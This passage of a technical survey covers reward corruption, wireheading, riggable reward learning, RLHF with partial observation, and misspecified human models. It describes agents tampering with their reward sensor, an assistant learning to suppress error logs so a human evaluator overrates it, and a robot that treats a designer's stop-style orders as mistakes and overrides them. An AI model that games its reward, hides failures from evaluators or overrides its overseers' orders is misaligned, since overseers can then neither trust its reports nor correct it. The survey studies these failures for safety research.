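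Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. They take it as a reason to specify how the two are connected, which the observation model does in inverse reward design.

### Limiting the corruption

The observed reward can be far from the true one, as in the shower and boat examples, so Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states instead of the size of the error. They assume that at most q states are corrupt, outside of any that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot.

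This limit is not enough by itself. Suppose there are ten states, none known to be safe, and at most two of them are corrupt. The robot can go to any state and stay there. After visiting all ten, it stays in the one with the highest observed reward. But the same observations are compatible with a world in which that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in this world, yet the robot gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step.

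Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen both to an agent that maximises the observed reward and to a Bayesian agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. It can happen to the Bayesian agent because that agent has no data that would distinguish a corrupt state from a very good one.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a Bayesian agent usually fails. If the agent considers such a world improbable and its prior is sound, it does well on average. But corruption often isn't random. The shower and the boat's loop cause trouble because the agent seeks out the states with inflated rewards.

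*Quantilisation* offers some protection without any extra data. Here the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays in the one it picks. If good states are common and corrupt ones are rare, it will probably land in a good one. With n states and the best threshold, its regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. It requires that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, conditions that rarely hold outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for agents that have to keep moving, but describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

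### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward it observes in a corrupt state is too high, it never receives evidence of the error. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can also learn about the reward of another. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower.

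The smallest example has two states and two possible rewards, 0 and 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. In each state, the robot receives a report on the rewards of both states, and the two reports agree that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The reports could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the robot can be certain that they are correct. With ordinary feedback, each report would cover only the state the robot is in. The robot could then rule out only the possibility that both reports are wrong, which leaves three of the four combinations of rewards.

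If reports disagree, the robot needs more of them. Suppose again that at most one state is corrupt, and the robot receives these reports about the shower:

| Where the robot is | Reported reward of the shower |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 |
| Hall | 0 |
| Shower | 1 |

At most one of these reports is wrong, so the two that agree must be right, and the shower is worth 0. Without the report from the hall, the robot would have two conflicting reports and could not tell which was right.

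Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can get from any state to any other and, for every state s, it can observe the reward of s

- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states.

If at most q observations can be wrong, then in any set of more than 2q observations, the correct ones form a majority and all agree. The agent therefore learns the true rewards in finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent then falls to zero.

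This voting method relies on corruption that depends on where the robot is, not on which state the report describes, as with a short circuit in the shower. If a supervisor is mistaken about showers, she gives the same wrong answer in every room, and that answer wins the vote. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need a different analysis.

Careful human evaluations can meet the condition, because the robot can return to the laboratory and ask about a state it visited elsewhere. Watching a supervisor act may not meet it, because her actions mostly reveal how she ranks the states within her reach. Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers disagreed about whether a robot that learns this way is vulnerable to corruption. Some argued that the robot has no incentive to corrupt something it treats only as evidence.

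They answer with an example in which the robot always sees the supervisor try to stay in a certain state, but she leaves it half the time. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may want to leave and often fail while a sensor fault makes the robot misperceive her action in that state. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the robot considers a sensor fault less likely, it stays in the state forever, and its regret is the largest possible if she wanted to leave. Everitt and colleagues add that such an example has to be more contrived than one in which an ordinary reinforcement learner fails, so these robots may be less vulnerable.

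### Value reinforcement learning

The robot in the shower came upon a fault by accident. A more capable agent might falsify its signal on purpose, which researchers call *wireheading*. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the incentive to do this. Their agent does not value the signal itself. It has a prior over possible utility functions, which play the part of the true reward, and it uses the signal to work out which one is right:

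P(u | s, r) ∝ P(u) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

So if the agent reaches state s and receives the signal r, it discards every utility function that doesn't give s the value r.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, with this change alone, the agent still ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. Every remaining utility function gives the state the value r, so the agent expects a utility of r. Russell's argument that an agent gains nothing from a reward it gives itself therefore holds only if the agent takes its own tampering into account, and this agent assumes that every signal is accurate.

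Their example is a chess program with two candidate utility functions. The true one, u₁, has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing. The other, u₂, has probability 1/3 and assigns +1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The program can either reach the neutral position or lose and fix its sensor at 1. If it loses and its sensor reads 1, it will infer that u₂ is correct and that the lost game is worth 1. It therefore chooses to lose, since the neutral position is worth only 0.

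To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare two predictions of the signal. One comes from the agent's model of the world, which includes its sensor. The other comes from its beliefs about utility. If the program loses with an honest sensor, both predictions give a probability of 1/3 to a signal of 1. If it also fixes the sensor, the first prediction rises to certainty and the second stays at 1/3. They allow the agent only those actions for which the two predictions match in every state that might result. Among these *consistency-preserving* actions, the value of an action simplifies to

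V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The signal no longer appears, so the agent has no reason to falsify it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than 0, and the program no longer wants to lose.

The agent can still learn under this constraint, which only stops it from choosing an action because it expects the action to move its beliefs in a particular direction. For example, someone who decides to look in the fridge shouldn't change their opinion about whether there is milk until they have looked.

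The result depends mainly on the *consistency assumption* that the two predictions agree in every state where the signal is honest. If they don't, the constraint forbids harmless actions or allows harmful ones. The designer therefore needs a prior over utility functions that predicts the same rewards as the agent's model of the world. Everitt and Hutter show how to calculate such a prior from a few states where she knows the signal is honest. Two such states were enough in a toy problem with 20 states and ten utility functions. In the same problem, an ordinary reinforcement learner always fixed its sensor at the maximum, whereas for most settings the constraint left the new agent only actions with an honest signal.

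They also assume that the signal is corrupted only when the agent deliberately tampers with it, which excludes accidents like the one in the shower. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how well the method works when the two predictions match only approximately.

### Agents that choose their own evidence

An agent that can choose whom to ask can steer what it learns without tampering with its sensors. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who can become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which goal is right and adopts the answer. The child can earn a reward of 10 with the banker's goal but only 1 with the doctor's.

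If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call learning of this kind *uninfluenceable*.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the learning process is *riggable*. The child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her meant losing a point under either goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Judged by either goal alone, the child would lose that point and gain nothing.

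An *unriggable* process falls between these cases. In such a process, no action changes the reward function the agent expects to end up with. The parents example would be unriggable if each parent's answer were an independent coin toss. The child couldn't push the result towards banking, but its choice of parent would still matter whenever the parents disagreed.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent on a grid version of this problem, in which the mother's answer counted as correct and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Its learning rule gave the two goals equal weight until it received an answer, so it went straight to the banker's money and calculated its reward as 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, while going directly to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

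The rule is at fault because it counts only the answers the agent has received. The agent could predict what the mother would say, and an agent that applied Bayes' rule to a fixed true reward would have used that prediction. Such an agent can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

To repair any learning process, Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the goal as what the agent would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the reward is what someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write its own message, but that message contains no information about the goal.

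In inverse reward design, the designer finishes the proxy before the robot starts to act, so the robot's actions cannot influence it. The drawback is that designers must settle a great deal in advance to make a learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### An honest evaluator who sees only part

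Reward reports can also mislead without any tampering. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, a person compares pairs of trajectories, the system fits a reward function that predicts her choices, and the agent then learns to maximise that function.

Suppose the evaluator sees only an observation O(ξ) of each trajectory ξ, such as a log file. She forms a belief B, which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ′ that could lie behind what she saw, and she rates the observation by its expected true reward:

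G_obs(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) × G(ξ′)

Here G is the total true reward of a trajectory. She then chooses between two observations with the usual exponential formula. This is a case of reward-rational choice in which the grounding function maps each observation to her belief about what happened. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the agent to do work that looks good to her.

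Lang and colleagues define two errors. A policy's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which she overrates its trajectories, counting zero when she doesn't overrate them. Its *underestimation error* is the corresponding average for underrating. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a larger overestimation error and looks better to her.
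- *Overjustification*: the policy has a smaller underestimation error and earns less true reward.

In one example of overjustification, a doctoral student spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures if each trajectory always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. A policy's apparent reward minus its true reward equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best policy, because the policy that looks best has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward. The human evaluator must therefore overrate it more than the truly best policy, underrate it less,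 or both.

### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also add a command that suppresses error messages, which lowers the reward for a failure to −6.

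After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are in place, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. The true totals are −5 for the hidden failure and 1 for stopping. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, she rates this log at −2. She rates a visible failure at its true total, −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises her rating by two points but lowers the true total by one.

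The table shows the average true reward of three policies and the average reward they appear to earn. "Suspicion" is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True, 50% chance of success | Apparent, suspicion 50% | True, 10% chance of success | Apparent, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
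| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should try it and log any errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. If the chance is only 10%, the assistant should stop without trying. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a log that doesn't mention CUDA that the assistant attempts the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

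More suspicion does not always solve the problem. If her suspicion is above 5/6, hiding errors no longer looks better than logging them, which is enough when the installation is worth attempting. When the chance of success is below one in three, stopping is best, but the assistant won't learn to stop at any level of suspicion, because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better. A failure leaves the same log as stopping would, and a success is visible.

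In the model, the evaluator's beliefs also stay fixed while the assistant's policy changes. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would not misjudge it on average. Real evaluators presumably fall between these two cases, since they may notice that silent logs have become common.

### When modelling the evaluator is enough

If the system knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can look for a true reward that would explain her ratings given what she thought had happened. From unlimited comparisons, it can learn her rating of every observation, up to a constant. Two candidate rewards remain indistinguishable if, apart from that constant, their difference averages to zero under her beliefs for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the *ambiguity*, and include only those that can be written as a sum of rewards for single states.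 If the set contains only zero, her choices determine the true reward of every trajectory up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, her ratings show only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. They could be worth 10 each, or 0 with normal logging and 20 with errors suppressed. A system that chose the second possibility would teach the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator and unlimited data.

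In a similar example, the ambiguity vanishes. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log records only errors for NumPy, so a silent success looks the same as stopping after Python. The system can nevertheless separate the two:

1. It compares the ratings for doing nothing and for failing immediately, which shows how much a failure costs.
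2. It adds this cost back to the rating for installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy. The result is the value of installing Python and stopping.
3. The rating of the ambiguous log is a known mixture of that value and the value of a silent success, so it can solve for the latter.

This works because each trajectory's reward is a sum over its states, and the same states appear in trajectories that the evaluator can identify.

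Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three settings, but in one of these the ambiguity remained, and they attributed that success to luck. They also prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. If ambiguity remains, a reward that fits the evaluator's choices can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF, as one of their examples shows. They suggest that an agent facing such ambiguity might act conservatively, as a risk-averse planner does with a posterior over rewards.

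### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, since she can't realistically have a probability for every possible trajectory of a complex system. She judges how strongly each feature is present, and her rating is a weighted sum of these judgments. The true reward applies the same weights to the features' actual strengths.

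They illustrate the idea with a simulated robot hand from a 2017 experiment. Evaluators watched it on video and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system with information about what the evaluators believed can treat the praise as evidence that grasping is good. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a clip in which she thinks the hand grasped the ball, and nothing else in the clip matters to her. The system infers a weight of 5 for grasping, but if the hand missed the ball, it gives the clip a score of 0.

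This works even if her beliefs are false, as long as they are varied enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if her feedback, interpreted through it, leaves no ambiguity about the true reward. One sufficient condition is that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes she has seen. If the camera never shows the table, she may never believe that the hand has scratched it, and her ratings then contain no evidence about scratches, just as a proxy written for an environment without lava contains none about lava.

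Nobody has a list of an evaluator's features, so Lang and Forré also show that the system can use a different set, as long as a linear map translates those features into the evaluator's and fits her beliefs about each observation. If the resulting model is complete, it can replace the true one. They propose taking the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, because other researchers have found linear maps from such representations to concepts that people understand.

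This proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré leave testing it to future experiments. The problem it addresses has already appeared in practice. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

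## What happens when the model of the designer is wrong

Any inference from a person's signal needs a model of how she produced it. If the model is wrong, Bayes' rule still returns a posterior, often one with little uncertainty. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer judges a proxy by the behaviour it leads to, makes only random mistakes, and chooses from options the robot knows.

### Do designers judge a proxy by its behaviour?

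In published work on self-driving cars, designers apparently tune the reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that train a simulated car by reinforcement learning. For eight of these, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their reward functions. In all eight cases, they had written a linear reward, watched what the car learned, and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied.

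Nine of the resulting rewards had enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Taken literally, the crashing car scores higher under seven of them.

Knox and colleagues also calculated, for each reward, how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −20. Driving then breaks even at two completed trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long, that is one crash every 25 km, counting the half-trip that ends in the crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

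This is a problem for a car that maximises its proxy, but much less so for one that treats the proxy as evidence of the intended reward. Many different crash penalties could have produced the driving that the designers accepted in their simulator. Inverse reward design does not rule those penalties out on the basis of the proxy, so the car can still treat crashes as far worse than the proxy implies, provided its prior allows for this.

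An experiment with a known task gives more reason for doubt. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the grid world used by Singh and colleagues. The grid world contains food and water, and the agent's goal is to avoid hunger, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents in a one-hour session.

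Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 (83%) led to the best possible behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 (47%) did so when they were in opposite corners, although the participants knew the reward had to work for every layout. Booth and colleagues argue that this supports inverse reward design, because a reward that works in some environments and fails in others is better treated as an observation about the intended reward than as its definition.

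The way participants chose their numbers fits the theory less well. Most of them (83%) at some point rated how good each condition was without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards over time stays at the water and drinks forever. A robot that inferred the designer's wishes from that behaviour would conclude that she wanted it to drink. If it knew she was rating conditions, it would at least learn that she considered being neither hungry nor thirsty best.

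The participants' choices also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over another function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test, one reward function led to an average cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

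The robot has to model the learner that the designer actually watched. If she tuned her proxy reward on a half-trained agent, but the robot assumes she saw the optimal behaviour for that proxy, it will infer that she approved of behaviour she never saw. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would make this mismatch common.

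### Rewarding the means as well as the end

The observation model allows for mistakes, but it treats each one as independent of the others. Many designers, however, habitually reward progress. Knox and colleagues found such *shaping rewards* in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of participants used them, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

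Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. A state's reward is what it is worth in itself, and its long-run value also includes what it leads to. Their example has three states:

- an ordinary state with a reward of 0, which the robot manages to leave with only a small probability at each step;
- a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where the robot can stay or move on;
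- a goal with a large reward, after which the robot returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose the robot leaves the ordinary state with probability 0.01 at each step and the goal is worth 100. One round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer adds a bonus that makes the stepping stone worth 5, a round earns 105 under this proxy, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The robot therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward, −1 per step.

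A much smaller bonus would also keep the robot on the stepping stone. The robot stays if the stepping stone is worth more than about 0.99, which is 1% of the reward for the goal. A proxy that mixes the true reward with a share of just over 2% of long-run value crosses this threshold. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share, however small, the robot ends up on the stepping stone if the goal is valuable enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

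The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar problems wherever the robot can rarely visit the best states and can easily stay in useful but unrewarding ones. They imagine an AI therapist that asks patients with compulsive habits to resist the habit for a minute at first, and later for longer. If the therapist earns reward for each short success and nothing after the patient is cured, it may never move on to longer exercises.

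A designer who watched for long enough would notice that the robot is stuck, but she could miss this in a 50-step test, where it reaches the stepping stone only about 40% of the time. Suppose she does miss it, and a second robot uses inverse reward design to decide whether she wants the first robot to reach the goal or really values the stepping stone at 5. If she could have written the proxy with or without the bonus, she compares average rewards per step, and β = 1, then the probability that she includes the bonus is 0.122 under the first explanation and 0.981 under the second. The odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the second explanation, which is wrong. If she adds the same kind of bonus in five similar environments and the second robot counts each proxy as independent evidence, the odds rise to about 33,000 to 1.

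The robot can protect itself by allowing for the habit. If it assumes that 5% of designers always add such a bonus, whatever they want, then five proxies with the bonus give odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of the wrong reward. More proxies can never raise the odds above 20 to 1, because a designer with the habit would have produced them all. The robot is still wrong about which reward is most probable, but it remains uncertain enough to have a reason to ask the designer.

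Designers can also shape rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method for doing this in 1999. In its simplest form, the robot receives a bonus when it arrives at the stepping stone and loses the same amount when it leaves, so it gains nothing by staying. Such a bonus doesn't mislead an inference based on the proxy's best behaviour. Of the publications that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight identified which part of the reward was shaping or discussed a guarantee that the shaping left the best behaviour unchanged.

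### Options she never had

People may also choose something because they didn't see an alternative. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye and she never notices the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

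The same mistake can reverse what a robot infers from a proxy. Suppose Alice's software offers her two presets. One sends the robot across two cells of lava, and the other sends it the same distance but across four. She wants the robot to avoid lava, so she picks the first. The robot believes that lava is worth either −10 or +10 to her, with equal probability, and wrongly assumes that her alternative was a route of the same length without lava. With β = 1, it becomes almost certain that she wants it to cross lava.

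If the robot had assumed that all three routes were available, it would have kept the odds of the two hypotheses at 50:50, because the choice would have been equally unlikely under both. A designer who dreads lava should have taken the dry route, and one who loves it should have taken the route with four lava cells.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with a simulated person who demonstrated routes through four small grid worlds with lava. They sorted the cases by whether the robot's assumed set of options was smaller than the person's, larger, or only partly overlapping, and by whether the best option was really available to her. In every class, the median regret relative to a robot with the right set was zero, so the error often made no difference to behaviour. The averages differed a great deal:

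| Robot's assumed options | Best option really available to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than she had | yes | 0.04 |
| More than she had | yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | yes | −0.001 |
| More than she had | no | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | no | 2.059 |

The top two rows mirror each other. If the person picks the same option from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both arrangements of the two sets are equally likely.

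In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot assumes, as in the lava example, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth. They therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This advice is based on demonstrations, however. With proxies, the assumed set also determines how surprising a choice is, as the calculations with extra proxies showed, so a larger set can distort the strength of the evidence even if it avoids a complete reversal.

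The robot can easily detect one error in its model of the person's options. If she does something the model rules out, the model is certainly wrong, and Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot then fall back on some safe default behaviour.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

The robot also needs to know how reliable the designer is. In the first two-route example, if the robot assumes β = 3 when the right value is 1, its estimate of the probability that the designer cares only about length is roughly 50 times too low.

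*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter of her reward, also between 0 and 1, determines whether she favours low or high numbers. The robot's model describes her perfectly unless the parameter is below 0.001, in which case she has an extra tendency, that the model leaves out, to pick numbers in a tiny band around 0.7. The band can be so narrow that the model is almost right about her overall behaviour. But if she picks 0.7, the best explanation is a parameter below 0.001, while the robot infers one near 1.

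Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the flaw has to sit exactly where the data fall. They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) averaged over the states the person visits. The number c is larger if the probability of an action changes more sharply with the reward. The bound requires *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that changing the reward in one direction can't make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

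In their experiments, the inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the person improved. Some simulated people were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The researchers also recorded ten real people steering a simulated lunar lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the robot's model step by step from near-perfect piloting towards an imitation of these people, the robot's error about where they wanted to land shrank.

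These results concern demonstrations, and the theory assumes that enough data would identify a single true reward. A proxy designed for an environment without lava never identifies a single true reward. Even where the bound holds, it limits the distance between two reward functions, not the damage in a new environment. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small difference between rewards can cause a large difference in performance.

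### Writing to work or writing to teach

So far, we have assumed that the designer writes her proxy reward for a robot that will take it literally. But she may know that the robot will interpret the proxy, and choose the weights to teach it what she wants. For example, a designer who wants the robot to avoid lava might add a penalty for lava even though the training environment has no lava.

Suppose the designer is equally likely to dread lava (−10 per cell) or not to mind it. A literal designer leaves the lava weight at zero either way, while a teaching designer adds a penalty if she dreads lava. In the test environment from the section on planning, the detour scores −5. The shortcut scores −2 if she doesn't mind lava and −12 if she dreads it. A robot that assumes a literal designer learns nothing about lava and takes the detour. A robot that assumes a teaching designer takes the shortcut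 whenever the weight is zero.

| | Robot assumes she is literal | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is literal | −5 | −7 |
| She is teaching | −5 | −3.5 |

The two wrong assumptions do different amounts of harm. A robot that misses a lesson gets −5, while one that sees a lesson where there was none gets −7. If lava were worth −50 per cell, the first robot would still get −5, but the second would get −27.

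Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), prove that this ranking holds for any problem in which the person and the robot share the same goal. The argument has two steps:

1. A teaching person chooses her signals to help a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with her as with a literal person.
2. A literal robot's interpretation is the best response to a literal person, so any other interpretation does no better with that person.

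A robot that wrongly assumes literalness therefore never does worse than one that wrongly assumes teaching. The paper's experiments with human data supported this conclusion. A robot can still do better by recognising a real lesson than by reading the person literally, as the last cell of the table shows, but it needs good evidence of teaching before it takes a missing penalty as permission.

### When the true reward is not on the list

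If the true reward is not among the candidate rewards, more evidence can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. This happened in simulations by Mindermann and colleagues when the agent wrongly assumed that the reward was linear.

The example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which terrain is described by its colour values, shows how badly the robot can go wrong. Suppose grass is pure green, lava pure red and the target yellow, and that the reward for a cell is a weighted sum of its red and green values. Yellow is full red plus full green, so the target's reward always equals the reward of lava plus the reward of grass. If the designer's choices show that the target is worth 20 and grass is worth −3, lava must be worth 23, and the robot would prefer it to the target. No prior over the two weights can prevent this without misrepresenting the value of the target or the grass.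 Worst-case planning doesn't help either, because none of the remaining candidate rewards penalises lava.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot should check how well any of its candidate rewards explains the person's behavior, which it can do by estimating β along with the reward. Suppose a person makes many choices between pairs of routes that differ by 2 points under the robot's best candidate. If 88% of her choices agree with that candidate, the estimate of β is about 1. If only half agree, the estimate is 0, so the robot treats her choices as random and should learn little from them.

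The robot can't tell from a low estimate whether the person is careless or cares about something it can't represent, but in both cases it shouldn't become confident. The check also fails if the wrong candidates explain all the evidence so far. In the colour example, they may perfectly explain every choice in an environment without lava, so the robot has no warning before it sees lava. Proxies from more varied environments would start to conflict, which would make a missing candidate easier to notice.

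### Why more observations cannot settle the matter

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot establish both a person's reward and her *planner*, the process that turns her reward into behaviour. Many pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. A robot would face this problem if it tried to learn designers' habits from their proxies along with their rewards.

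Three such pairs explain a designer who picks the dirt proxy 88.1% of the time in the two-route example:

| Her true weights (grass, length) | How she chooses | Probability of the dirt proxy |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | usually picks what is better for her (β = 1) | 0.881 |
| (+2, +1) | usually picks what is worse for her (β = −1) | 0.881 |
| any | follows a fixed habit that ignores her reward | 0.881 |

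Reversing the signs of both β and the weights leaves β × w unchanged, so the top two rows agree in every environment and for every set of proxies. The habit in the last row can also match them if it specifies a probability for each choice. The robot therefore could not learn whether this designer likes grass, however long it watched her.

Unlike the ambiguity about lava, this one can't be removed by adding a suitable lava route to the training environment. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove it either, because adding two minus signs hardly makes a theory more complicated, and a realistic account of human planning, with all its biases, may well be longer than any of the absurd alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a person's reward and what counts as her mistake, and that it can't get these from any amount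 of observation.

Inverse reward design already makes such an assumption. Fixing β above zero rules out designers who reliably pick what is worse for them and designers who ignore their reward. The theorem shows that the method's conclusions depend on a premise that the proxies cannot confirm, not that the method fails. People make a similar assumption when they interpret one another, and it seems safe to assume that Alice doesn't systematically write the opposite of what she wants.

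The milder errors are harder to rule out. A designer who rewards the stepping stone out of habit and one who values it for its own sake can write the same proxy rewards in every environment, and both kinds of designer are plausible. The robot needs information from outside the proxies to tell them apart. Booth and colleagues could identify their participants' errors because they had set the task and knew what counted as success. A robot could learn what errors designers make from similar cases in which the goal is known, but it would have to assume that designers make the same errors when the goal is not known.

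Researchers have had mixed results learning biases this way. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others, in a 2019 study, tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of related tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite work by Lawrence Chan and others in which a robot that knew how a person was irrational could sometimes infer her reward better than it could infer a perfectly rational person's.

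### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty about the reward gives a robot a reason to ask questions and to let someone stop it. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article for the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this reason disappears once the robot has taken in all the evidence it expects to get. The robot then does what is best according to its posterior. It may still be uncertain, but if it would learn nothing useful from another answer, its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer.

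The lava shortcut shows how this could happen with a wrong posterior. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that the designer dreads lava. Asking would save 7 points if the designer does, so it would save 0.007 points on average, and the robot won't ask if asking takes even one extra step.

Now suppose that she does dread lava and orders the robot to take the detour. With β = 1, a designer who doesn't mind lava would give this order by mistake about 5% of the time. The order therefore raises the probability that she dreads lava from 0.1% to about 2%. The detour is better only if that probability is above 30%, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and crosses. A second order would raise the probability to about 31%, and the robot would take the detour, if it treats the two orders as independent. If its list contains no reward that penalises lava, it will cross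 however many times she orders the detour.

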